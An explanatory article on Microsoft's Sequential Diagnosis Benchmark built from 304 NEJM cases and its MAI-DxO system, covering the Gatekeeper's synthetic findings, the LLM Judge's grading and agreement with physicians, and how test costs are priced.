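# Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark of 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases

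## What sequential diagnosis is and what Microsoft published

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is a test of medical diagnosis that Microsoft researchers built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient and must ask for each further finding. In the version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026, Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could look things up, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

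The system, called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions that makes one language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, act as a panel of five doctors. Microsoft had already described the benchmark and the system in June 2025 in a preprint, a paper released before peer review. The preprint and the *Science* paper differ enough that numbers from one often do not apply to the other.

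### Diagnosis as a series of decisions

A doctor starts with a patient's complaint and has to gather the other relevant facts. Along the way, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far. A question or test is useful if its answer could change that list. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's first announcement of the work, gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever, whose doctor looks at blood tests and a chest X-ray before settling on pneumonia.

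This example uses invented numbers. A woman comes in with a cough and a fever. The doctor asks about her household and learns that a relative there has tuberculosis. The differential is now 55% for a viral infection, 40% for bacterial pneumonia and 5% for tuberculosis. A routine blood count would probably be abnormal with any of them, so it would barely change the differential. A chest X-ray would change it more, so the doctor orders one, and it shows a shadow on the lung. Suppose X-rays show such a shadow in 90% of patients with pneumonia, 80% of those with tuberculosis and 5% of those with a viral infection. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching percentage, then rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives about 84% for pneumonia, 9% for tuberculosis and 6% for a viral infection. Tuberculosis is now the second most likely diagnosis, and missing it would be serious, so the doctor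 sends off a sputum sample. It comes back negative. No other test seems worthwhile, so the doctor stops testing and treats her for pneumonia.

The doctor also has to decide when to stop testing. A hastier doctor would have skipped the sputum sample, and a more anxious one would have added a CT scan that was unlikely to change the treatment.

Computers have done this arithmetic since the 1960s. In 1968 G. Anthony Gorry and G. Octo Barnett described a program for sequential diagnosis that kept a probability for each disease, updated it by Bayes' rule after every finding (the multiplying and rescaling above), and chose tests by their expected cost. A test is worth ordering if its cost, plus the expected loss from diagnosing afterward, averaged over the test's possible results, is less than the expected loss from naming the best available diagnosis now. If no test meets this condition, it is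 time to diagnose. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Bharat Nathwani began building Pathfinder, a system on similar principles that helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. Horvitz is also the last author of the Microsoft study. A user of such a program could trace exactly why it recommended a test, but someone first had to supply the probabilities linking each disease to each finding, which in practice limited a program to one specialty. A language model needs no such table and accepts any complaint in ordinary words, but its ranking of diseases comes with no explicit calculation that a doctor could check.

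### The cases

SDBench's cases come from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), a teaching exercise that NEJM publishes as *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. Typically, the patient's doctors present the history, examination and early results. An expert discussant then reasons through the differential diagnosis and commits to an answer, and a pathologist presents the biopsy or other test that establishes the diagnosis.

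The journal's editors favour cases that are hard to diagnose and instructive to work through. King and Nori count them among the most diagnostically complex in clinical medicine and note that they often take several specialists to solve. Microsoft's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), uses 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, without further selection. The diagnoses range from a few ordinary ones, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to very rare ones, such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a biologically active teratoma, a kind of tumour.

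These cases suit a benchmark because each has a settled answer to grade against and because they are hard enough to distinguish good performance from excellent performance. But their mix of diseases is very different from a clinic's. A family doctor who hears about a cough and a fever is right to think first of common infections, while anyone who knows the case appeared in NEJM has good reason to consider them less likely. Skill at diagnosing NEJM cases may therefore not carry over to ordinary practice, and King and Nori accept that MAI-DxO still needs testing on everyday presentations.

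### Why exam questions stopped being informative

For years developers measured medical AI with multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US. King and Nori wrote in mid-2025 that AI had reached near-perfect scores on the exam within three years. *GPT-5 Surpasses Doctors in Medical Reasoning Benchmarks*, by a team at Emory University, reports scores of 95.84% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 91.04% for its predecessor GPT-4o on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on that exam. Because both models miss so few questions, a gap of under five points is a weak reason to prefer one to the other.

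On SDBench, the same two models are about thirty points apart. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 49.3% in the preprint. The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), reports that GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored 78.9% in the later study, a figure taken from the study's public manuscript. The gap is approximate because the scores come from different versions of the study. It also can't be attributed to the step-by-step format alone, because SDBench uses cases that are harder than exam questions as well as giving findings only on request.

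Still, the format probably matters. Whoever writes a case summary has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing which findings to include. If the summary reports a bone marrow biopsy, the reader learns that somebody saw a reason to do one. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit and trained as a doctor, said in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A multiple-choice question reveals even more, because the right answer is among the options.

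Nori and colleagues name the faults that such tests can hide. One is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. A related one is anchoring, where an early guess biases how later evidence is interpreted. They also worry about indiscriminate test ordering, which a written summary cannot expose because the results are already there and cost nothing. And someone reading a summary never has to judge when the evidence is sufficient, because the information runs out.

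Evidence from outside Microsoft suggests that models can reach a correct final diagnosis despite weak earlier steps. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored language models on five domains of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reported that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential. SDBench scores the final diagnosis and adds up the cost of the work-up, but it does not grade the differential, so a poor differential lowers a model's results only if it leads to a wrong answer or unnecessary tests.

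### The two versions of the study

Microsoft published the work twice, with the same title and the same fifteen authors. The preprint came out with King and Nori's announcement of 30 June 2025, when they were still preparing to submit it for peer review. The *Science* paper appeared on 22 October 2026, alongside a second announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the table, "base model" means the language model underneath MAI-DxO, and accuracy is the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis.

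| | Preprint | *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | 22 October 2026 |
| Peer review | No | Yes |
| Base model for the headline result | OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Cases | 304 from NEJM | 304 from NEJM, plus 325 emergency department records |
| Human conditions | Physicians without references | Physicians without references; physicians with textbooks and online sources |
| MAI-DxO accuracy, NEJM cases | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on configuration | 83.2% |
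| Physician accuracy, NEJM cases | 20% | About 22% without references; 36.1% with them |

The best-known claim from 2025 was that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The usual claim now is "more than twice", mostly because the physician comparison changed. In the preprint, the physicians had no textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, a restriction that King and Nori defended as a fair comparison to "raw human performance". EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) explained that the *Science* version kept a condition without references and added one with them, in which physicians scored 36%. The newer system is still nearly four times as accurate as the physicians without references.

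The top AI accuracy fell slightly, from 85.5% with o3 to 83.2% with the newer GPT-5. This is weak evidence of a decline, because Microsoft configured the o3 system for maximum accuracy, with tests costing an estimated $7,184 per case, compared with $5,430 for the GPT-5 system. Both base models are also old by now. OpenAI released GPT-5, the model behind the *Science* result, in August 2025, and it is more than a year behind the current models.

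King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than physicians, and Reuters repeated the cost claim in 2026, but this is true only of configurations that give up a few points of accuracy. In the preprint, the version with 79.9% accuracy cost $2,397 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians, but the version with 85.5% accuracy cost more than twice as much as the physicians. In the later figures, reported by 字母榜, the version with the headline accuracy of 83.2% cost more than the physicians with references, who averaged $4,725. A version with a budget limit cost $2,241 and reached 80.9%.

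The *Science* version adds emergency department records, which partly address the objection that NEJM cases are unlike ordinary medicine. According to ICT&health, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these records and physicians scored 46.8%. MAI-DxO did slightly worse than on the NEJM cases and the physicians did better, as one would expect if the patients were more like those physicians usually see.

Outsiders can also now run the test. In June 2025 King and Nori called SDBench and MAI-DxO research demonstrations that were not yet publicly available. The project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *SDBench*, now links to public code for the benchmark. Users must license the NEJM cases from the journal. The hospital records come from MIMIC, a collection without patients' names, and require training and a data use agreement. Five fully synthetic cases are free to use, but only for development.

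The page also describes a change in how the researchers divide the cases. For the preprint, they hid the 56 most recent cases from the developers until the method was final. The released benchmark has training, validation and test sets, and the published results cover the last two together. Developers normally look at validation cases while they tune a system, so a combined score can include cases that influenced the design. This makes it a somewhat weaker guide to performance on new patients than a score on hidden cases alone.

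## How a published case becomes a simulation

A clinicopathological conference article is several pages long and includes the diagnosis. The doctor or AI system working on the case, called the diagnostic agent, sees only a short opening text. A language model called the Gatekeeper uses the full article to answer the agent's requests. Because the 304 cases are consecutive, the researchers could not leave out cases that were hard for their own system.

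### The opening text and the three actions

The opening text is usually two or three sentences long. Nori and colleagues give the example of a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms continued despite antimicrobial drugs. Another example describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy areas on a lung scan, and a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%.

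When the simulation starts, the man's doctors have already ordered a scan and a blood test. His hematocrit is unusually high, a useful clue that the diagnostic agent receives without having to order the test. In cases like this one, SDBench skips the first few diagnostic decisions.

From there the agent has three possible actions:

- **Ask** about the patient's history or the physical examination, for example whether she has travelled recently.
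- **Order a test**, such as a CT scan of the chest with contrast.
- **Diagnose**, which ends the case. The agent can do this only once.

The agent types each request in its own words instead of choosing from a menu, so it has to come up with each test itself. When it gives a diagnosis, another language model, the Judge, compares it with the published one.

AI systems could make several requests in one turn, with a limit of five questions or three tests for MAI-DxO. Physicians used a chat window and made one request at a time, so they could see each result before choosing the next test. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO both ways on the 56 held-out cases. Its accuracy was 83.9% either way, but making one request at a time lowered the cost per case from $5,084 to $3,991. They still used grouped requests for their main results because clinicians who reviewed the set-up considered them more realistic.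 Ordering tests together spares patients repeated blood draws and lets a hospital laboratory process the samples together.

### What the Gatekeeper reveals

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper was o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It had the full article, including the final diagnosis, and followed rules that physicians had devised. The main rule was to reveal only what a doctor could learn from the question or test requested. If the agent ordered a complete blood count, it got the results. If it ordered "blood work", the Gatekeeper refused, because the request could mean dozens of different tests.

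The rules are stricter for findings that would reveal the diagnosis. The agent must explicitly order a scan before it sees the result. A pathognomonic finding, one that establishes a disease by itself, appears only if the agent orders the exact test that would show it. The Gatekeeper must not interpret results, suggest diagnoses or give hints. This removes much of the help that a written summary gives its reader.

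The ban on interpretation cannot be complete, because every reply is text. An agent that orders an X-ray gets a written description of the abnormalities, so someone has already done the skilled work of reading the image. Questioning the patient is also easier than in a clinic. The Gatekeeper describes symptoms in clinical language, much as a medical record would, whereas a real patient might forget a symptom or describe it badly. Nori and colleagues compare the Gatekeeper to an oracle. They chose to measure accuracy and cost, and left out skills such as empathy, which other researchers had tested in conversations between AI systems and patients.

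Time doesn't pass in the simulation, so a biopsy result comes back as quickly as a blood pressure reading, and the patient doesn't get worse before it arrives.

### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

In early trials, physicians and language models made many requests for details that the published case did not contain. The Gatekeeper originally answered these requests with "Not Available", but Nori and colleagues found two problems with this.

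One problem with answering "Not Available" when an article didn't report a test was that the reply gave away information. If an article reports a bone marrow biopsy but no lumbar puncture, an agent that orders both gets a result only for the biopsy. The difference shows which test the patient's own doctors chose, which is a clue because they eventually found the diagnosis. An agent could even order a long list of tests to see which ones had results.

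The "Not Available" response also discouraged reasonable approaches that differed from the published one. Two good doctors can reach the same diagnosis through different tests. If the article covers only one set of tests, a doctor who orders the other gets stuck for reasons unrelated to skill.

Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper write a synthetic finding whenever the article lacked the answer. The finding is supposed to fit the rest of the case and reflect what the test would probably have shown. The agent is not told that the finding is synthetic.

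*Safe to Stop?* (2026) makes the opposite choice in a different benchmark, which uses the hospital records of 1,834 emergency patients, each with one of nine types of diagnosis for abdominal pain. An AI system can choose from 12 groups of tests. If the record lacks a result, the benchmark returns a message that no result exists and still charges the system for the test. This avoids invented evidence, but a missing result can again reveal that the patient's doctors thought the test unnecessary. The paper describes its benchmark as a replay of logged records and does not claim to simulate what would have happened if doctors had ordered different tests.

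Missing results are probably less of a problem in that benchmark, because it offers a short list of common tests for a common complaint. SDBench accepts any request about any disease, so without synthetic findings far more requests would go unanswered.

### Case 18-2025, turn by turn

One example shows how much the Gatekeeper has to invent. *Case 18-2025* (Wood, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 63-year-old woman who became breathless on exertion. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on the case on 26 June 2025, which they give as its publication date, so the language model could not have learned the answer in training. They printed the whole exchange and labelled each reply as real or synthetic, though MAI-DxO did not see the labels.

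| Round | Real replies | Synthetic replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions | Main complaints; how the breathlessness and swelling developed; other symptoms | Medicines; past operations and procedures |
| 2. Questions | Smoking, alcohol and drugs; family history | Dry eyes and swollen glands; joints and skin; work, travel and exposures |
| 3. Questions | Earlier scans | Urine output and the reason for one medicine; abdominal and back pain; earlier liver and kidney problems; painless lumps |
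| 4. Tests | Blood count and metabolic panel; two markers of inflammation | Serum IgG4 |
| 5. Tests | BRAF V600E mutation | Biopsy; leg X-rays |

Twelve of the 21 replies were labeled synthetic, including half of the test results. However, each label covers a whole reply, and a synthetic reply can contain facts from the article. For example, the synthetic reply about dry eyes and swollen glands repeats the woman's statement, from an earlier real reply, that she had had a dry mouth for two months. Only her denial of the other symptoms was new.

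The opening text described a female patient with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue in the middle of her chest, behind her abdominal organs, and around her heart and blood vessels.

MAI-DxO started with five broad questions. The real replies described two months of worsening breathlessness, so bad that the patient needed three pillows to lie down. Her legs and abdomen were swollen, and she was very thirsty and urinated a lot. The synthetic list of medicines included desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine production, which she had started about eight days earlier.

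The next five questions were mostly about autoimmune disease and harmful exposures, and revealed little. According to one real reply, the patient had a son with lupus. In the synthetic replies, she worked in an office, lived in a wooded part of New England and had stiff hands from rheumatoid arthritis.

In the third round, MAI-DxO asked why she was taking desmopressin. The Gatekeeper replied with another synthetic finding, that endocrinologists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, in which the body has too little of the hormone that limits urine production. MAI-DxO also asked whether she had had any scans, and the Gatekeeper gave the real findings from two CT scans and an MRI, which showed soft tissue surrounding both kidneys and the aorta.

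MAI-DxO got the results of these scans without ordering any of them, by asking about the patient's history. SDBench charges for questions only as part of a visit, so MAI-DxO paid nothing extra. This is reasonable if the scans were already in her record, since a real doctor would read the reports. But it means the rule that scans must be ordered explicitly doesn't always apply, and a well-chosen question can save thousands of dollars in simulated costs.

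At this point MAI-DxO listed three possible diagnoses. The first was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can form masses in many organs. The second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in bones and organs. The third was lymphoma. To distinguish between them, MAI-DxO ordered some cheap routine tests and a blood test for IgG4, an antibody whose level is often high in IgG4-related disease.

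The synthetic IgG4 result was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86. The real results showed a normal blood count and clear signs of inflammation. MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third.

MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney with five named stains, X-rays of both legs, and a test for the BRAF V600E mutation. The synthetic biopsy result showed foamy histiocytes with the staining pattern expected in Erdheim-Chester disease. The synthetic X-rays showed abnormally dense shafts in the bones of both legs, another typical sign. The mutation test result, which was real, was positive. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease and kept that answer when automatically asked whether it was sure.

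### Whether synthetic findings make diagnosis too easy

The Gatekeeper can see the final diagnosis when it writes a synthetic finding. The finding might therefore clearly confirm an agent's correct suspicion, or clearly rule out a wrong one, when a real hospital's result would have been unclear.

Several results in the transcript could have had this effect, and some are more worrying than others. A hospital would probably also have found the bone abnormality shown on the leg X-rays, because most patients with Erdheim-Chester disease have it. The X-rays look suspiciously helpful because MAI-DxO had named that abnormality as its reason for ordering them.

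The normal IgG4 result was weaker evidence than MAI-DxO's new ranking might suggest, because a sizeable minority of patients with IgG4-related disease have normal levels. The result probably didn't change the outcome, since a biopsy would have been the sensible next step at any IgG4 level.

The diabetes insipidus could have mattered more. It is a well-known sign of Erdheim-Chester disease, although IgG4-related disease can also cause it, and MAI-DxO had this information before ordering any tests. If the Gatekeeper made it up, MAI-DxO received an important clue that wasn't in the article. The article probably did mention it, though the labels are too coarse to confirm this. Great thirst and frequent urination both appear in a real reply, and the synthetic list says that desmopressin was started eight days earlier, when the patient also had one of her real CT scans.

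The biopsy is the best example of a result that might have been less clear in a hospital. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Challenges of Multisystem Erdheim-Chester Disease* describes a 79-year-old man who had the same disease, but whose early biopsies did not provide a diagnosis. He later developed bone pain and lost vision, and the disease affected his heart. He also lacked the BRAF mutation, so neither of the tests that confirmed the woman's diagnosis would have confirmed his as easily. This is a single case that his doctors presented because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often such biopsies fail.

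The diagnosis of the woman in Case 18-2025 depends on a real mutation result as well as the synthetic biopsy. The mutation result describes histiocytes in a tissue sample, so her doctors must have taken some kind of biopsy. The Gatekeeper may have labelled its biopsy reply synthetic because MAI-DxO asked for a different site or different stains.

Similar reasoning applies to many other cases, because the articles usually report the test that established the diagnosis. 字母榜 describes a case from the *Science* paper in which MAI-DxO suspected scurvy and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C. An article about scurvy would almost certainly report the patient's vitamin C level. The Gatekeeper has to invent a decisive result mainly when an agent chooses a different test from the one the patient's doctors used.

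The Gatekeeper's role still makes some distortion likely across 304 cases. Suppose a biopsy detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it. A hospital would miss the disease in one of every five such patients, but a Gatekeeper that always gave the most likely result would never miss it, even though each reply would look realistic. If a diagnosis needed two such tests with independent errors, both would be positive for 64% of these patients in the hospital and for all of them in the simulation.

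Perfect tests would raise every agent's accuracy, but not by the same amount. Suppose one agent thinks of the right disease in 85% of cases and another in 30%, and each then orders a test to confirm it. With perfect tests, they score 85% and 30%. If the tests fail one time in five and neither agent recovers, they score 68% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 55 percentage points to 44, but the better agent is still 2.8 times as accurate. Real agents could order another test after an unclear result, so they would lose less accuracy but spend more money.

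Clean synthetic findings therefore give more reason to doubt SDBench's absolute scores and costs than its ranking of agents. An agent that never considers the right disease will miss it even when the findings are clean. But the ranking could still be unfair if one agent handles contradictory results better than another, because SDBench would rarely test that skill.

Without the diagnosis, the Gatekeeper would have to guess what an unreported biopsy showed, and might report a lymphoma in a patient who had scurvy. It might be better to keep the diagnosis in the file but make synthetic test results wrong as often as real ones are. This would require an error rate for every test and disease, and doctors often don't have good figures for rare diseases.

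### What the physicians' audit found

Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, some real and some synthetic. The physicians looked for clues that gave away the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the result, and pathognomonic findings that came too early. They flagged eight responses (1.6%) as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

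Physicians found no leaks in the 508 Gatekeeper responses they reviewed. This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper rarely breaks its rules in an obvious way, but it can't show that leaks never happen. If the responses were a random sample and the physicians would have caught every leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per response, at the usual 95% confidence level. Case 18-2025 has 21 responses, if each numbered reply counts as one. At a 0.6% rate, about 12% of cases that long would contain a leak. The true rate could be much lower.

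The audit provides much less evidence about whether synthetic findings are too clean. In Case 18-2025, for example, MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy, and the reply described the cells and stains without naming a disease. A physician checking for the four faults would have no reason to flag it. If invented biopsies gave a clear answer more often than real ones do, the difference would show up only across many cases.

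Someone could check this by collecting the synthetic results for one common test and comparing their positive rate with the test's known sensitivity. The preprint does not report this comparison, the number of correct diagnoses that relied on a synthetic result, or the share of replies across the benchmark that were synthetic.

### The Gatekeeper in the *Science* version

The basic design did not change between the preprint and the *Science* paper. On the project page for the *Science* paper, Nori and colleagues describe a Gatekeeper that returns the real result if the case contains it and a realistic synthetic one if not. 字母榜 describes the later study the same way. The objection about clean results therefore applies to the 83.2% accuracy in *Science* as well as to the preprint's scores.

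It is less clear that the audit still applies. The 508 responses came from the preprint's Gatekeeper, and 字母榜 mentions no new audit in its account of the *Science* paper. A different language model, or the same one with different instructions, might leak more or less often. In the released benchmark, the Gatekeeper depends on the configuration the user chooses, so two teams with different Gatekeepers could get different scores for the same diagnostic agent.

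The release includes the Gatekeeper's instructions for writing synthetic findings, so a team with access to the NEJM cases could make some of those findings inconclusive and measure how much accuracy falls.

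## How diagnoses are graded and tests are priced

Language models help score the final diagnosis and estimate the cost of the work-up, so SDBench's results depend partly on how reliable those models are.

### The Judge and its five scores

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the Judge. Using the full case file and a rubric written by physicians, it compared the agent's answer with the published diagnosis on the core disease, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer was. Simply comparing words would work poorly because doctors have several names for the same disease. A program that did so would mark "Hodgkin's disease" wrong if the published diagnosis was "Hodgkin lymphoma", although the two are identical.

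The table below gives the five scores, with an invented example of each. In all of them, the published diagnosis is mitral valve endocarditis (an infection of the heart's inner lining) caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

| Score | Meaning | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Identical to the published diagnosis, or more specific | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis of the mitral valve, with a stroke caused by infected material from the valve |
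| 4 | Right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Right general category, with a major error | Fungal endocarditis |
| 2 | Only superficially similar | Heart failure from a leaking mitral valve |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Kidney stones |

A diagnosis that scores 4 or 5 counts as correct, because an answer that close to the published one would lead to largely the same care. For example, if a patient had endocarditis caused by a particular bacterium, a doctor who suspected only bacterial endocarditis would still take blood cultures, start antibiotics and soon identify the bacterium, while a doctor who suspected a fungus would choose the wrong drugs.

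Choosing between a 3 and a 4 takes judgment. An answer scores 4 if it lacks a "secondary qualifier" and 3 if it has a major error in "critical specificity". Leaving out the bacterium in a case of endocarditis could arguably fit either description, since the best antibiotic depends on it. The Judge would probably give "bacterial endocarditis" a 4, because Nori and colleagues use a similar pair of answers as an example of wording that leads to the same treatment, but some specialists would be stricter.

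The rubric also penalizes hedging. An agent that answers "endocarditis and lupus" scores 3 because it added an unrelated disease to the correct diagnosis.

Diagnoses that score 1, 2 or 3 all count as equally wrong in the accuracy figure. Under the rubric, a diagnosis that scores 1 would probably lead to harmful care, while one that scores 3 may be nearly correct. Two agents with 80% accuracy could therefore pose quite different risks to the 20% of patients they misdiagnose.

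### How closely the Judge agrees with physicians

A model may not apply a physician-written rubric as physicians would. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in a report that models used as judges can be biased and can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

Nori and colleagues therefore asked in-house physicians to grade 112 diagnoses independently. These came from the 56 held-out cases. For each case, the physicians graded one diagnosis from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one, chosen at random, from a human participant. The researchers reduced all the scores to "correct" or "incorrect" and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

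κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of diagnoses on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "correct". A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa's correction for chance matters when an agent is usually right. If physicians accepted 90% of an agent's diagnoses, a Judge that accepted every diagnosis would agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

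The Judge and the physicians agreed almost as often on MAI-DxO's diagnoses as on the human ones, although kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO and 0.87 for the humans. They disagreed on five diagnoses in total, and the only split that fits both kappas is three for MAI-DxO and two for the humans. They therefore agreed on 53 of 56 MAI-DxO diagnoses (94.6%) and 54 of 56 human diagnoses (96.4%), so the kappas don't clearly show that the Judge was less reliable at grading the AI system.

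The kappas differ because chance agreement differs. Nearly all of MAI-DxO's answers were correct, so two graders would agree on about 82.1% of them by chance. Most of the human answers were wrong, but by a smaller margin, which gives a chance agreement of about 73.0%. The formula then yields:

- **MAI-DxO:** (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821) ≈ 0.70
- **Humans:** (0.964 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730) ≈ 0.87

In four of the five disagreements, the physicians accepted a diagnosis that the Judge had rejected, so the Judge's mistakes made scores slightly too low. The same arithmetic implies that the Judge accepted 49 or 50 of MAI-DxO's 56 diagnoses, while the physicians accepted 51 or 52.

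Five disagreements in 112 is a rate of 4.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%. Even 10% would be far too low to explain the gap of roughly 60 percentage points between MAI-DxO and the physicians in the preprint. An error rate in this range could matter when comparing two AI systems three points apart, unless the Judge's mistakes affect both equally.

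The check has other limits. The graders worked for the company whose system they were grading, and Nori and colleagues don't report whether the graders knew which answers were MAI-DxO's. They also don't report how often two physicians disagreed, so it's unclear whether the Judge agrees with a physician as often as another physician would. They tested the Judge on only one AI system's answers but used it to grade models from several companies, and it might be less accurate on those.

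### When a model grades its own answers

In the preprint's headline results, o3 was both the Judge and the base model inside MAI-DxO. This is a reasonable concern because language models often rate their own answers too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in the GPT models it tested and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after controlling for the quality of the answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, which in SDBench could help any OpenAI model against its competitors. The bias was small, but comparable to the 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

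SDBench leaves less room for such a bias than many other uses of model judges, because its Judge has the published diagnosis to consult and the answer it grades can be as short as "Erdheim-Chester disease". A judge deciding which of two essays is better has no right answer to consult and may reward a style like its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that reference answers significantly affected the self-preference of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

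A model may give its own answers high marks because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers, and counts only the excess as bias. The physicians' regrading allows a similar comparison here. The judge, o3, accepted one to three fewer of MAI-DxO's diagnoses than the physicians did, which is evidence against favouritism. Fifty-six diagnoses are too few to exclude a small bias, but a large one would probably have shown up.

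More human grading would settle the matter, but it is expensive. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* studies methods that use a few human labels to correct many model judgments. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. SDBench is probably in a better position, because its Judge can read the answer in the case file instead of having to diagnose the patient. The Judge's agreement with physicians was about 95%, which is higher than MAI-DxO's accuracy.

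A remaining risk is that o3 makes the same mistake in both diagnosing and grading. For example, if it wrongly treats two rare diseases as the same, it might name the wrong one inside MAI-DxO and then accept that answer as the Judge. The case file should often prevent this, because the expert discussant usually explains how similar diseases differ. Of the 112 diagnoses, the physicians also found only one that the Judge had accepted and they would have rejected.

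The *Science* version keeps the 1-to-5 scale and the cut-off of 4. On the project page, Nori and colleagues link to the Judge's prompts and code and explain that the user's choice of configuration determines which Judge a run uses. Researchers with access to the NEJM cases could therefore regrade the same answers with another company's model. The two kappas apply to the preprint's Judge and would not necessarily hold for a different one.

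### How an order becomes a price

A visit to the doctor costs $300 in SDBench and covers any number of questions about the patient's history and physical examination. The visit ends when the agent orders a test, and a new one begins if the agent then asks another question. In Case 18-2025, described above, MAI-DxO asked all 15 of its questions before ordering anything, so they counted as one visit.

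Tests take more work to price, because agents order them in their own words. Nori and colleagues used a language model to translate each order into one or more Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which American doctors and hospitals use for billing. A complete blood count with an automated count of each type of white cell, for example, is 85025. A biopsy of the tissue around a kidney might need separate codes for taking the sample, guiding the needle with a CT scanner, examining the tissue and applying special stains.

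Microsoft's researchers priced the tests by looking up their billing codes in a 2023 price table that one large US health system had published under federal price transparency rules. They found relevant codes for more than 98% of the tests. A language model estimated prices for the rest.

The 98% figure measures how often the system found a code that seemed relevant, not how often a professional medical coder would have chosen the same one. The preprint reports no check of the codes comparable to the physicians' check of the Judge. An agent's wording could also affect the price. MAI-DxO's biopsy order in Case 18-2025 named five stains, and such an order could produce more codes than a physician's request for "a biopsy", even if a hospital would have done the same work for both.

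In this invented case, a man has had a cough for two months. All the prices except the $300 visit fee are also invented.

| Agent's action | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks four questions about the cough | First visit | $300 |
| Orders a blood count and a chest X-ray | $30 + $170 | $200 |
| Asks two questions about work and travel | Second visit | $300 |
| Orders a CT scan of the chest | One code | $900 |
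| Orders a lung biopsy through a flexible tube | $1,600 for the procedure + $200 for examining the tissue | $1,800 |
| Diagnoses sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease | No charge | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$3,500** |

If the agent had asked all six questions at the start, the total would have been $3,200, and another 20 questions in that first visit would not have raised it. This pricing rewards an agent for taking a thorough history before it orders tests, which is usually good medical practice, but it leaves out the extra time a doctor would spend on a long interview.

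One NEJM case shows how much money a good question can save. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With a plain prompt, o3 kept to the hypothesis that antibiotics had poisoned the patient. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

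That saving depended on an honest answer, and a real patient might well have denied drinking hand sanitizer.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

Nori and colleagues use money partly as a proxy for other burdens. Invasive and slow tests tend to be expensive, so an agent that keeps costs down will often spare the patient some pain and waiting. However, a lumbar puncture is often cheaper than an MRI scan, even though it requires a needle in the lower back and can cause a severe headache, so an agent that considered only price would sometimes choose the test most patients would rather avoid.

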